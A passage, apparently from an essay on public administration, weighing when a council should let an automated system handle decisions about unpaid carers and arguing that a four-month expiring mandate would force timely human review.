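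| Expiring mandate | The system, within limits, for four months | The officer calls the carers before renewing |

The case for individual consideration is weaker for opening hours than for most decisions about the carers. One timetable serves forty families, so nobody can set it on the merits of a single case. The case is much stronger for the hour of help the daughter needs at home each morning, which the council can grant or refuse to her alone. If the council refuses, she has good reason to want to hear it from a person who has listened to her describe her mornings.

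If a trial found that monthly messages from a system identified more exhausted carers than the officer's calls did, Coglianese and Lai would have a good reason to let the system look for them. Binns and Susienka could agree, since finding out who is struggling is different from deciding what to do for them. They would disagree if the system was also better at choosing who should get the help, because Susienka would still want a person to make that choice and take responsibility for it.

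An expiring mandate is compatible with any of these arrangements, since it sets when someone must review the delegation but not who decides in between. It would also have made the inquiry's work easier. If the mandate had run for four months from January, the officer would have had to renew it in May, a month before the daughter collapsed, and the inquiry could have asked which carers the officer called and what they said. Under the yearly approval, the inquiry has only a signature given before the daughter started arriving late.
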